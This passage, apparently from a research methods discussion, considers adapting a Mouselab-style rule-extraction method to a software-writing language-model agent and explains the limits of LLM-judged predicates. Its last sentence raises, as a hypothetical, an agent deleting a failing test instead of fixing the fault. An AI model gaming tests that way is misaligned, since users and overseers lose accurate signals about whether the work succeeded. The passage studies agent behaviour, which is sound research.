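A researcher could apply the same method to a language-model agent that writes software by grouping its actions into kinds, such as editing a file, running the tests, asking the user and stopping. A rule might then be "if the last test failed and the user has set no limit on changes, edit a file". Almost every conversation is unique, so the researcher would need to restart the agent many times from the same saved point to estimate how often it chooses each kind of action.

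The predicates would also be less reliable than those for Mouselab, where a program can check exactly whether a node is a leaf. Deciding whether a user has set a limit requires a judgement about text, probably by another language model. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, then for a rule with three predicates, at least one will be wrong in about 14% of cases. Grouping the actions also hides their content. A rule could correctly predict that the agent will edit a file without showing whether it will fix the fault or delete the failing test.
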